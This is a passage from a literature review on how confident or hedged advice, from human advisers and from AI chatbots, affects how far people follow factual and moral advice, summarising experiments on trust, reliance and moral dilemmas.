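Without feedback, participants adopted a confident adviser's estimate almost completely, and they followed inaccurate advisers as closely as accurate ones. Some of the effect of confidence is reasonable, because an adviser who is only 30% sure of an estimate gives a weaker reason to adopt it. But confident advisers who were wrong every time had undue authority, because participants could not tell them from accurate ones.

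The score of 0.53 for inaccurate advisers with free feedback seems surprisingly high, because these advisers had been wrong about every photograph. The formula may partly explain this, since it ignores the direction of a change. A participant who moved ten pounds away from the advice got the same score as one who moved ten pounds towards it, so the figures may overstate how much participants trusted bad advisers.

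When feedback was for sale, people with confident advisers bought less of it. Only 35% bought any, compared with 53% of people with unsure advisers, and they bought it for an average of 0.63 of the five photographs, compared with 1.58. Participants who never bought feedback gave confident advisers about twice as much weight as unsure ones (0.83 against 0.42), whereas among buyers confidence made no difference. Buyers may have been more careful people to begin with, so this doesn't prove that feedback changed how they responded to confidence. The researchers assigned advisers at random, so the difference in purchases is better evidence that a confident tone made people less likely to seek feedback that could have shown the confidence was unjustified.

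Moral advice looks most like the condition without feedback. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that extensive practice with clear, immediate feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that people rarely get such feedback in life, even on matters of fact. Police officers, for instance, grow more confident in their ability to detect lies as they gain experience. With moral advice, it is often unclear what would count as feedback. If the student reports her friend and the university expels the friend, the student learns what reporting led to but not whether it was right, since she could deeply regret even a right decision.

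However, she could ask a teacher, discuss the case with another friend, or think about it for another day. Doubt made participants more likely to buy feedback, and if a hedge similarly makes her more likely to take one of these steps, it could reduce her deference even if she ends up agreeing with the chatbot. That would be an important benefit of hedging, and an experiment that measured only her rating straight after the answer would not detect it.

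Advisers have little incentive to admit doubt. Backus and Little (2018) built a mathematical model of experts who want to seem competent. Incompetent experts are more likely not to know an answer, so saying "I don't know" damages an expert's reputation. In the model, checking experts' claims afterwards is never enough to make them admit uncertainty, but honesty becomes possible once the model accounts for how difficult the problem is. The same may be true of moral questions. Nobody can check the verdict about the copied essay, but the student could see that thoughtful people disagree about such cases, which would give her less reason to think badly of an adviser who found it hard.

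### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

An adviser can sound unsure or confidently say that the outcome is uncertain. Gaertig and Simmons separated the two in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, people predicted the results of basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. The advice came from well-calibrated betting markets, and the researchers varied how the adviser worded it. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, gives the results for each wording.

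| Wording | How people rated it |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure but …" | Worse than confident advisers |
| "I am very confident that …" | Better than advisers who made no such claim |
| A range of outcomes | No worse than certain advice |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win the game" | Better than certain advice |
| "I am X% confident that …" | The same as certain advice |
| "… will probably win the game" | Worse than certain advice |

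Participants were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice when they made their own predictions. When they had to choose an adviser, more than 80% chose one who gave an approximate chance over one who was certain. Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers benefit from expressing themselves confidently but gain nothing from false certainty.

This conclusion is hard to apply to moral advice. People most readily accepted ranges and numerical chances, but as the earlier sections explain, it is often unclear what a numerical chance of being morally right would mean. An adviser who doesn't want to invent a number is likely to say "I'm not sure, but" or "probably", the two wordings that people rated badly. The adviser could instead be confident about how close the case is, as in "This is a hard case, and the reasons for reporting her are only slightly stronger." Participants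 in the sports studies didn't dislike advisers who made a similar kind of statement, that one outcome was "more likely" than another.

The sports results are less encouraging for moral dilemmas for two further reasons. First, in one of the studies, the preference for uncertain advice was stronger when the stated probability was higher. People may therefore welcome a forecast of 90% much more than one close to 50%, but users tend to need help with moral questions when the reasons are closely balanced. Second, people know that a baseball game depends partly on luck. Rude (2023) predicts that experts who give ranges will seem more credible when people think the uncertainty is random, and less credible when they think the answer is knowable. If this is right, a user who believes that moral questions can be worked out may take a hedge as a sign that the adviser hasn't done the work, while a user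 who doubts that there are moral facts might mind the hedge less.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later measured directly how much stating uncertainty affects uptake in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*. Across 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people made a prediction, then saw an adviser's best guess and, in some conditions, a confidence interval. For example, one participant might read that two football teams would probably score 45 points in total, while another also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In the ten studies on sports, adding the interval made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's prediction over their own. This small effect was statistically significant in only five of the ten. The advice came from a statistical model in most of the studies, though two presented it as coming from a person.

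Putting an interval around a prediction can make people slightly more likely to follow it, even when the prediction is worthless. In some of their studies, Gaertig and Simmons gave people partly or entirely random predictions, and the effect of the interval didn't depend on the quality of the advice. So stating uncertainty doesn't automatically make people less likely to give advice more weight than it deserves.

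Gaertig and Simmons suggest that one reason for the effect is that an interval lets people check their own guess. Someone whose prediction falls outside it may feel that they are wrong. A range in a moral answer could put similar pressure on users. The student rated reporting her friend at 30 out of 100. If a chatbot says that thoughtful people would rate it anywhere between 50 and 90, the answer expresses a lot of uncertainty but also places her outside the range of thoughtful opinion. She might change her rating more than if the chatbot had simply said "you should report her".

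### Experts who sound unsure

Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) proposed that expressing doubt could make experts more persuasive. People expect experts to sound sure and novices to sound unsure, so an expert who admits doubt surprises them and they pay more attention to the message. In three experiments with consumers, experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty, and non-experts when they expressed certainty. The extra attention helps only if the expert has good arguments, because people who read a weak argument closely are more likely to notice that it is weak.

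It would be good if hedges in moral advice worked this way. If a hedge led the student to think harder about fairness to her classmates, she might move further towards reporting her friend. Her uptake would then increase because of the reasons, and she would defer less to the adviser.

However, the effect may not be real. In *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024) repeated one of the three experiments, on restaurant recommendations, with 1,018 participants. Their study was a Registered Report, so a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. They found no sign that doubt made experts more persuasive. Instead, certainty did, by 0.28 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.52). For non-experts, the effect of certainty was 0.10 standard deviations and not significant.

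Overall, certainty increased persuasion by 0.18 standard deviations. This means that a random reader of the certain recommendation would be more persuaded than a random reader of the uncertain one about 55% of the time. The reason the reviewer gave for being certain or uncertain didn't have the effect Løhre and colleagues had predicted. They see their results as support for the confidence heuristic. This is a single replication of one of the three experiments, so it doesn't settle the matter, but it is a large one, and it leaves little reason to expect users to trust a chatbot's moral advice more when the chatbot seems expert but unsure.

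In courtroom research, *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009) found that expert witnesses were most credible when they showed moderate confidence. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the replication, which compared certainty with uncertainty, because credibility could peak between the two. Credibility ratings also don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

### Doubt about moral matters

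None of the experiments above involved a moral verdict. A direct test would give all participants the same verdict and reasons, vary only how sure the adviser sounded, and measure their judgments before and after the advice. Research on moral character and on political disagreement is closer to the subject, although it measures other things.

Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, studied how people judge someone who hesitates. Participants read about two men who each found a wallet full of cash. Both made the same choice, but one decided quickly and the other took his time. Participants thought better of the quick decider when both men did the right thing, and worse of him when both kept the money. His speed suggested that he had no mixed feelings, which made his good or bad motives seem clearer.

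Hedging a moral claim could similarly affect what people think of an adviser's character. An adviser who says "I'm not sure, but I think you should return the wallet" may seem tempted to keep it. In a real dilemma, hedging might make a better impression. Someone who hesitates over the copied essay may seem to take both friendship and fairness seriously, while an adviser who answers at once may seem not to care about one of them. Unlike the confidence heuristic, this effect would depend on how listeners judge the adviser's values rather than her knowledge. They would need no feedback to make that judgment, so she could gain or lose moral authority as soon as she speaks. But the participants judged people who acted rather than people who gave advice, and they didn't have to decide what to do themselves.

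*Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) found that people also think less of experts who leave the decision to the person who asked. Doctors often have good reasons to let patients choose, and philosophers who worry about moral deference would say the same of moral advisers. An adviser who acts on those reasons may still seem less expert than one who gives a verdict.

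Hedges may have a better effect when people already disagree. In *Conversational Receptiveness* (2020), Yeomans and colleagues trained an algorithm to identify language that makes a writer seem receptive, or willing to engage seriously with opposing views. This language included hedges, acknowledgment of the other person's view, points of agreement and positive phrasing. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively were less likely to receive personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. When the researchers taught people a "recipe" for receptive writing, readers rated the resulting messages as more persuasive.

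Hedges alone can't be credited with this result, because the recipe combined them with several other features, any of which might have had a larger effect. The result also rests on readers' ratings of how persuasive the messages were, and as in the donation study by Maier and colleagues, high ratings don't necessarily mean that anyone was persuaded. Still, someone who starts out disagreeing with a chatbot, as the student does when it tells her to report her friend, might react less defensively to "I think" than to "clearly".

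But a hedge in a receptive message does not necessarily express doubt, just as in the academic prose that Hyland studied. If such hedges make people more willing to accept a moral claim, they increase the writer's influence without showing readers how likely she is to be right.

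## Experiments with AI answers to factual questions

Researchers have also tested how people respond when chatbots express doubt, mostly on questions with known answers, such as medical facts and capital cities. Known answers let researchers check whether a hedge makes people follow the AI less in general or only when it is wrong. Hedges usually made people trust the AI's answers less. In one experiment they also made people's own answers more accurate, but participants could search the internet, so hedges may not work the same way in moral advice. None of the experiments in this section asked a moral question, and none compared factual claims with contested opinions, as Wu and colleagues did.

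### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer from memory. Everyone could search the internet. One group worked without AI, and the others also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had collected these answers in July 2023 from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a much older system than today's chatbots. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

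One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. For two other groups, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a hedge in half of the answers. One of these two groups saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other saw general ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones.

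| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Desire to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that saw no hedges. First-person hedges made people less confident in the AI, less likely to agree with it and more accurate. General hedges had smaller, nonsignificant effects in the same direction on these three measures.

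People who never saw the AI's answers still agreed with 58.4% of them, so only the agreement above that level can come from the AI. Unhedged answers raised agreement by 22.5 points. First-person hedges reduced that increase by about 6 points, so most of the AI's influence remained. The people without AI were also the most accurate, though this is less surprising because the AI was wrong half the time by design.

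Hedges did not significantly change participants' ratings of how able, honest and well-meaning the system seemed. This is some evidence against the idea that a chatbot gains credibility by admitting doubt. People who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system, and one complained that it was too non-committal to trust.

People also explained the two kinds of hedge differently. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed it to the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw general hedges. People who saw general hedges more often attributed it to conflicting sources or the difficulty of the question (51.5%, compared with 41.3%). A few participants suspected that the system hedged to appear thoughtful or avoid liability.

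If people read moral answers in the same way, "I'm not sure whether you should report her" would suggest to the student that the chatbot may not know, and she might ask someone else. "It's not clear whether you should report her" would suggest that nobody knows, and she might stop looking for an answer, even if the chatbot was unsure only about the lecture notes.

### Hedges compete with the rest of the answer

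Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found a much larger effect in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They showed 25 people trivia questions about the capitals of little-known countries, along with only the opening words of a reply from an AI called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's". Without seeing the capital Marvin named, participants said whether they would rely on the answer or look it up later.

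Participants relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when it used either a booster or a plain phrase such as "The answer is", but only about 10% of the time when it hedged. A chatbot that omits hedges can therefore seem as reliable as one that uses boosters.

The phrases came from nine models from 2023, including versions of GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude. Without special instructions, only 5% of the models' answers contained a hedge or booster. Across a range of prompts, most of which asked the models to express their certainty, 20% of answers contained boosters and 14% contained hedges. Answers with boosters were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32% of the time, so the wording was some guide to accuracy. But someone who relied on every boosted answer would have been wrong almost half the time.

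The hedges probably mattered so much in this experiment because participants had nothing else to judge the answers by and could look up the correct answer without penalty. In the medical experiment, a hedge was a few words at the start of a full answer with explanations and links. Moral advice from a chatbot usually comes with reasons too, so its hedges are more likely to have the modest effect that Kim and colleagues found.

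Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when people learn from experience. New groups of 25 played 50 rounds and found out after each one whether Marvin had been right. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost a point for relying on a wrong one. For one group, boosters always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones. For another, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. The second group scored lower, even in later rounds, after Marvin's wording had become reliable. A few confident errors can apparently make people worse at using accurate signals of confidence. Users rarely get feedback like this on moral advice.

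### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well a model's explanations convey its confidence to readers. They asked GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 multiple-choice questions from many academic fields, and they asked gpt-4o-mini trivia questions. They estimated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Across the experiments, 301 people read the models' explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

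People were much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.

| | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

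So the models had useful information about their own reliability, but their explanations conveyed little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in explanations of different lengths. Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording expressed more certainty. They also trusted long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". But they were no better at spotting errors when the explanations were longer.

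The effect of length on confidence could weaken hedges in moral advice. If a chatbot hedges its verdict on the copied essay and then adds three paragraphs about fairness and friendship, the hedge lowers the student's confidence, but the paragraphs may raise it again. The extra length might bring better reasons, which would justify some of the added confidence, but the experiment suggests that length alone can have a similar effect.

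The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings of answers where the two already matched, such as low-confidence answers that included the words "not sure". For these answers, readers' confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected these answers afterwards, so no reader had used a chatbot that always matched its wording to its confidence.

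People may trust a chatbot most when it expresses moderate doubt. In an experiment with 156 people, a simulated language model helped players of the word-guessing game Codenames while expressing low, medium or high uncertainty. Players trusted the model more, were more satisfied and performed better when it expressed medium uncertainty than when it expressed low or high uncertainty, whether or not its help was accurate. This resembles the finding that jurors believed moderately confident expert witnesses most. But if moderate doubt increases trust even when the help is poor, a chatbot that always sounds moderately unsure could gain more trust than it deserves.

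### Less reliance or fewer errors

Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting its answer when it is right. A hedge that makes people follow the AI less often can reduce overreliance but also increase underreliance, and the overall rate of agreement with the AI does not separate these effects.

Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that is right on 50 of them. She normally follows 80% of its answers, but only 40% of its hedged answers.

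| | Right answers followed (of 50) | Wrong answers followed (of 50) | Overall reliance | Her correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 40 | 40 | 80% | 50 |
| Hedges on a random half | 30 | 30 | 60% | 50 |
| Hedges on wrong answers only | 40 | 20 | 60% | 70 |

Hedging at random and hedging only wrong answers both reduce the user's overall reliance on the AI from 80% to 60%. Random hedges don't make her more accurate, because she rejects 10 more wrong answers but also 10 more right ones. If the AI hedges only its wrong answers, she rejects 20 more of them and no additional right ones.

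In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges gave more correct answers than those who saw none, even though the hedges were random and, by this arithmetic, shouldn't have helped. To find out why, Kim and colleagues looked separately at the questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. The table shows how often people followed its answer in each case.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
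|---|---|---|
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| General group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| General group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

The first-person hedge lowered agreement by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and by 3.0 points when it was right. The general hedge lowered agreement by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and by 11.7 when it was right, so it reduced reliance more but less selectively. The analysis was exploratory and used only four questions of each kind, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

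The hedges themselves gave no indication of which answers were wrong. A likely explanation is that they prompted people to check, and checking exposes wrong answers more often than it casts doubt on right ones. When an answer had a first-person hedge, 34.1% of people reported doing their own internet search, compared with 23.0% when it had none. Some participants said they checked the system's links or Google because it had expressed uncertainty.

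First-person hedges may also have made people warier of answers that had no hedge. When an unhedged answer was wrong, people in the first-person group found the right answer 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% of the time for people who never saw a hedge and 32.8% for the general group. The researchers didn't test this comparison directly. If the difference is real, an occasional "I'm not sure" makes users warier of the chatbot as a whole, which would help when it is often wrong but could lead them to rely on it too little when it is usually right.

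Steyvers and colleagues found that people can recognise doubtful answers without being able to improve on them. In the multiple-choice experiments, readers also had to answer the questions themselves, using only the model's response and their own knowledge. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped readers judge when to doubt the model, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate.

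A much larger study found that signs of low confidence lowered people's accuracy ratings about equally for right and wrong answers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a drug. Some saw a label, a percentage or a sentence that indicated high or low confidence. Those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those shown low confidence. Participants rated only one screenshot and made no decisions based on it, so the study can't show whether they would have checked a doubtful answer.

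The researchers then told participants whether the chatbot had been right. After that, participants' trust depended mostly on whether the answer was correct, and the type of indicator no longer affected it. But trust fell further after a confident wrong answer than after an unsure one, much as confident witnesses lost credibility when their errors were revealed.

### Whether people check, and what they check

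If hedges help mainly by making people check, then where the doubt appears in an answer matters. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people and eight difficult medical questions. The answers came from gpt-4o-mini, and again half were wrong. All participants saw the same text and could follow links or search the web.

A quarter of the participants saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw it in one of three forms: a bar giving one score for the whole answer, red highlighting on individual words, or a diagram with a separate score for each supporting or opposing argument. These displays convey the same kind of doubt as hedges do.

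Highlighting individual uncertain words in red increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about 6 points both when the AI was right (82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (51.7% to 57.3%), so the highlighting increased overreliance. Perhaps marking a few words made the rest of the answer seem reliable. The bar and the diagram did not significantly change agreement, although both made people less confident in their own answers.

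The diagram of arguments also discouraged people from checking the AI's answers. They clicked on a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without any display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One participant saw no need to check because the AI seemed to have summarised everything important. The checking people still did was better targeted, since they searched for 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. But none of the displays made people significantly more accurate.

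This result is relevant to moral answers that set out the considerations on each side. If the student sees arguments for and against reporting her friend, each marked with how uncertain it is, she may feel that the chatbot has already done the thinking. She could then be less likely to ask a teacher or notice what the list leaves out. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest a more favourable explanation, that people could judge the answer's reliability from the diagram and had less need for other sources. But accuracy did not improve, so it is hard to say that people judged the reliability well.

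Users may also see that something is doubtful without knowing what to do about it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that picks out uncertain passages in long answers, explains the concern and suggests how to respond. In a study with 18 people, the tool helped them check answers more efficiently than confidence cues alone did. The study is small, but it supports Karnatak and colleagues' proposed standard that a system should tell users what they can do about its limitations.

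### The same phrase, different odds

A hedge can also fail because the model and the reader use the same words differently. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions of uncertainty, averaging 336 ratings each. On their scale, "impossible" is 0, "toss-up" is 0.5 and "definite" is 0.99. They then had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 use such expressions while answering maths, science and medical questions.

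If the models used the words as people do, the human values would be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This was generally true in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set tested. But when GPT-4o answered school maths problems, the human values were higher for wrong answers more often than not. The models also tended to use "possible" with higher confidence than people do.

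This could lead people to rely too little even on a model that hedges consistently. People take "possible" to mean a 42% chance on average. Suppose a model says "possible" about answers that it gets right 80% of the time. A reader who gives those answers a 42% chance will reject many that she should accept. Developers can correct this for factual questions. Duan and colleagues used the models' record of right and wrong answers to work out what probability each phrase should stand for, but no such record exists for moral verdicts.

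Percentages don't remove the ambiguity either. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some took a confidence percentage as the chance the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

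### What carries over to moral questions

Some of these effects depend on how people read an answer, and there is no obvious reason for them to disappear when the subject is moral. Users probably also read an unhedged moral verdict as confident, trust a verdict somewhat less when it begins with "I'm not sure", and find long answers more convincing than short ones.

The size of the effects is less likely to carry over. Experimenters chose questions that participants couldn't answer, so participants depended heavily on the AI. The student already has a view about reporting her friend, so she may rely less on the chatbot, and a hedge would then reduce its influence by less. People may also pay less attention to a chatbot's uncertainty about personal matters. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users and found that 79% thought it was important to know when a chatbot was not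 confident about health or medical advice, compared with 58% for relationship and family advice.

A hedge could still prompt the student to check the facts. In the medical experiment, 92.9% of the answers from people without AI drew on an internet search, and that group as a whole did better than those who saw the AI's answers. But if the chatbot is unsure whether loyalty outweighs fairness, the student can't look up the right answer. A search would give her more opinions, and she would have to decide which to trust.

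In that respect, she is more like the people who had to answer multiple-choice questions using only the model's response and their own knowledge. They learned when to doubt the model, but this didn't help them find better answers. She may be better off than they were, because thinking about what she owes her friend could improve her judgment, while someone who has never studied physics can't work out the laws of motion just by thinking. The factual experiments can't show whether a hedge would lead her to do that thinking.

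They also can't show whether moral hedges would make people's judgments more accurate, because researchers can't measure overreliance or underreliance on a disputed moral verdict without an answer key. If a hedge lowered agreement with a chatbot's moral advice from 81% to 75%, it might have steered people away from bad advice or from good advice. In the worked example of 100 questions, an experiment on moral advice could fill in only the overall reliance column, which shows 60% for both random and perfectly placed hedges.

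## Experiments on how far people follow AI moral advice

Researchers can measure how much moral advice changes people's judgments, even though they can't mark the advice as right or wrong. In experiments on moral dilemmas, advice from chatbots has usually changed people's judgments, and by about as much as the same advice from a human. This held even when people said they trusted the chatbot less. None of the experiments in this section set out to vary how confident the advice sounded, but they can show how much influence hedging would have to reduce.

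### Contradictory advice on the trolley problem

When ChatGPT was new, it sometimes recommended sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes advised against it, depending on the wording of the question. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) used these contradictory answers to test whether its advice affects people. Each participant saw a screenshot of one of six answers, three in favour of the sacrifice and three against. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral adviser.

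Participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and someone can save them by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the bridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of using the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

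In both dilemmas, people who read advice in favour of the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it than those who read advice against it. In the bridge dilemma, most people agreed with the advice they read, whichever side it took. Naming ChatGPT as the source did not significantly change the effect of the advice, although a reduction in the bridge dilemma was close to significant (p = 0.054).

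These results come from only 767 (41%) of the 1,851 Americans Krügel and colleagues recruited. At the end, the researchers asked participants who had advised them and which side the advice took, and excluded anyone who didn't answer both questions correctly. They had registered this rule in advance, so they didn't choose it to improve the results. But the findings describe people who read the advice closely enough to remember it. If the other 1,084 took in little of it, the average influence on everyone who saw the advice was probably smaller.

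The exclusions could also exaggerate the effect on careful readers. Someone who firmly opposes pushing the stranger might misremember advice to push him as advice against it. The advice didn't change this person's mind, but the rule removes her from the data. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but excluding people based on what they remember afterwards can undo that.

Participants didn't seem to notice how much the advice had affected them. When Krügel and colleagues asked whether they would have made the same judgment without it, 80% said yes. Yet the judgments they said they would have made on their own still leaned towards the advice they had read. Only 67% thought that other people would have judged the same way without advice. Someone who doesn't notice an influence has no reason to correct for it. If the student with the copied essay comes to think that reporting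 her friend was her own idea, she may not see why the chatbot's hedging should matter.

The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the advice in favour, the advice against or both moved people. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, included such a group in a study in Japan. Without advice, 50.5% of 111 people approved of using the switch and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people each received advice on one of several tasks. GPT-4 wrote all the advice, but half of these participants read that it came from an expert. In the switch dilemma, advice in favour raised approval and advice against lowered it, whether or not people read that it came from an expert. In the bridge dilemma, advice had no significant effect.

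Ikeda suggests that reasoned advice may not change judgments that rest on negative emotions, such as the horror of pushing someone to his death. A lopsided starting opinion alone doesn't seem to stop advice from having an effect. In another task, only 21.6% of people who got no advice preferred a male surgeon with 20 years of experience to a female surgeon with 30, but more did when the advice favoured him. This comparison is somewhat rough, because the people who got no advice took part separately and answered several sets of questions in one sitting.

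### Less trust, similar influence

People tend to be wary of moral advice from machines. Landes and colleagues cite Myers and Everett (2025), who found that people rated human moral advisers as more trustworthy than AI advisers even when both gave identical advice. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, as their paper is titled, suggests one possible reason. Utilitarians judge acts by their overall consequences, so they would generally push the stranger off the bridge, and people may expect a machine to reason the same way.

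Landes and colleagues tested whether this distrust reduces uptake, using more ordinary dilemmas. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would fetch $300 online. Altruistic advice recommended keeping the promise, and egoistic advice recommended taking the higher price. GPT-4o wrote all the advice in four-sentence passages. Participants in all three studies lived in the UK and gave their judgments on a 100-point slider from the egoistic option to the altruistic one.

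In the first study, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. Half of them thought it came from ChatGPT, and the rest thought it came from Frederick Shields, a fictional adviser with a PhD in philosophy. People who read egoistic advice gave judgments about 13 points more egoistic than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but his advice did not have a significantly greater effect on their judgments.

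The estimated difference between the two advisers' effects was only about 2 points, but with so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be as large as the 13-point effect. The result therefore doesn't prove that the advisers were equally persuasive.

The second study, with 490 people, tested the role of trust more thoroughly. Participants first judged a dilemma and then helped try out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with special instructions. They asked it two questions of their own and read its advice on a third problem. It gave half of them sensible answers and the other half answers that were often absurd. One participant who asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share was told that daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants would help. Everyone then read one of the sensible passages from the first study, presented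 as the same chatbot's advice, and judged the original dilemma again.

The absurd answers badly damaged AdviceAI's reputation but not its influence. The table shows the average change in judgment, calculated from the regression coefficients that Landes and colleagues report. Positive numbers indicate moves towards the altruistic option.

| Earlier answers from AdviceAI | After altruistic advice | After egoistic advice |
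|---|---|---|
| Sensible | +6 | −18 |
| Absurd | +11 | −18 |

Egoistic advice moved people's judgments 18 points whether AdviceAI's earlier answers had been sensible or absurd. Altruistic advice seemed to work slightly better after absurd answers, but the difference wasn't significant. This result is more precise than the first study's. After sensible answers, altruistic and egoistic advice pulled judgments 24 points apart, and the data make it unlikely that absurd answers reduced this gap by more than about 5 points.

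Participants who had seen the absurd answers also said they were much less willing to follow AdviceAI's advice, even though they had just followed it as much as the other participants had.

Human witnesses and advisers in earlier experiments, by contrast, lost influence or credibility when people learned of their errors. One reason for the difference may be that Sah and colleagues' participants couldn't assess an adviser's next estimate for themselves, whereas people who had read about the potted plants could see that AdviceAI's next answer made sense.

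### Advice without reasons

Two experiments have compared moral advice with and without reasons, and neither found that reasons made a significant difference. They therefore give no clear evidence that people follow the advice because the reasons persuade them, rather than because they trust the adviser. Such evidence would have been good news, since it would suggest that people weren't deferring.

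Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran an experiment with 1,269 people, published as *Justification optional* (2026). An early version appeared as *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. Participants considered a single sacrificial dilemma and saw advice that either included a short justification or only recommended an option. They followed both kinds of advice about equally readily, including when they thought it came from a human moral adviser. The researchers suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, people may want somebody else to settle the question and care less about who settles it or what reasons they give.

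Participants also rated the adviser's moral authority and how plausible the advice was. The first set of ratings came only from people who had followed the advice, so it can't show why they followed it. People who rejected the advice might have rated it just as highly, and those who followed it might have called it plausible because they had already acted on it.

Landes and colleagues' third study reused the AdviceAI set-up with 663 people, but this time the chatbot was always sensible during the trial questions and always gave egoistic advice at the end. One group read the advice with good reasons, such as what the seller might do with an extra $100. A second group read the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to match the length of the other answers. A third group read the advice with absurd reasons, such as that laptops are known to become sentient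 and might feel underappreciated at the lower price.

| Justification | Average move towards the advice (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | about 10 |
| No reasons | 7 |
| Absurd reasons | −7 |

The figure for good reasons is calculated from the averages that Landes and colleagues report. They found no significant difference between good reasons and no reasons, though a real advantage of a few points is possible. Absurd reasons pushed people away from the advice, but the researchers hadn't predicted this effect and recommend caution about it.

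Their explanation is that people check an answer only closely enough to rule out obvious nonsense, then defer to it if it seems good enough. An answer about sentient laptops fails this check, while a sensible recommendation passes with or without an argument.

Bare recommendations may have worked for a reason other than deference. The case for selling the laptop online is easy to see, because the seller gets $100 more, so a recommendation to do so could prompt people to think of that reason themselves and give it more weight. Researchers could test this with a dilemma in which the best argument for one side is hard to think of. If a bare recommendation for that side still worked as well as a full argument, deference would be the more likely explanation.

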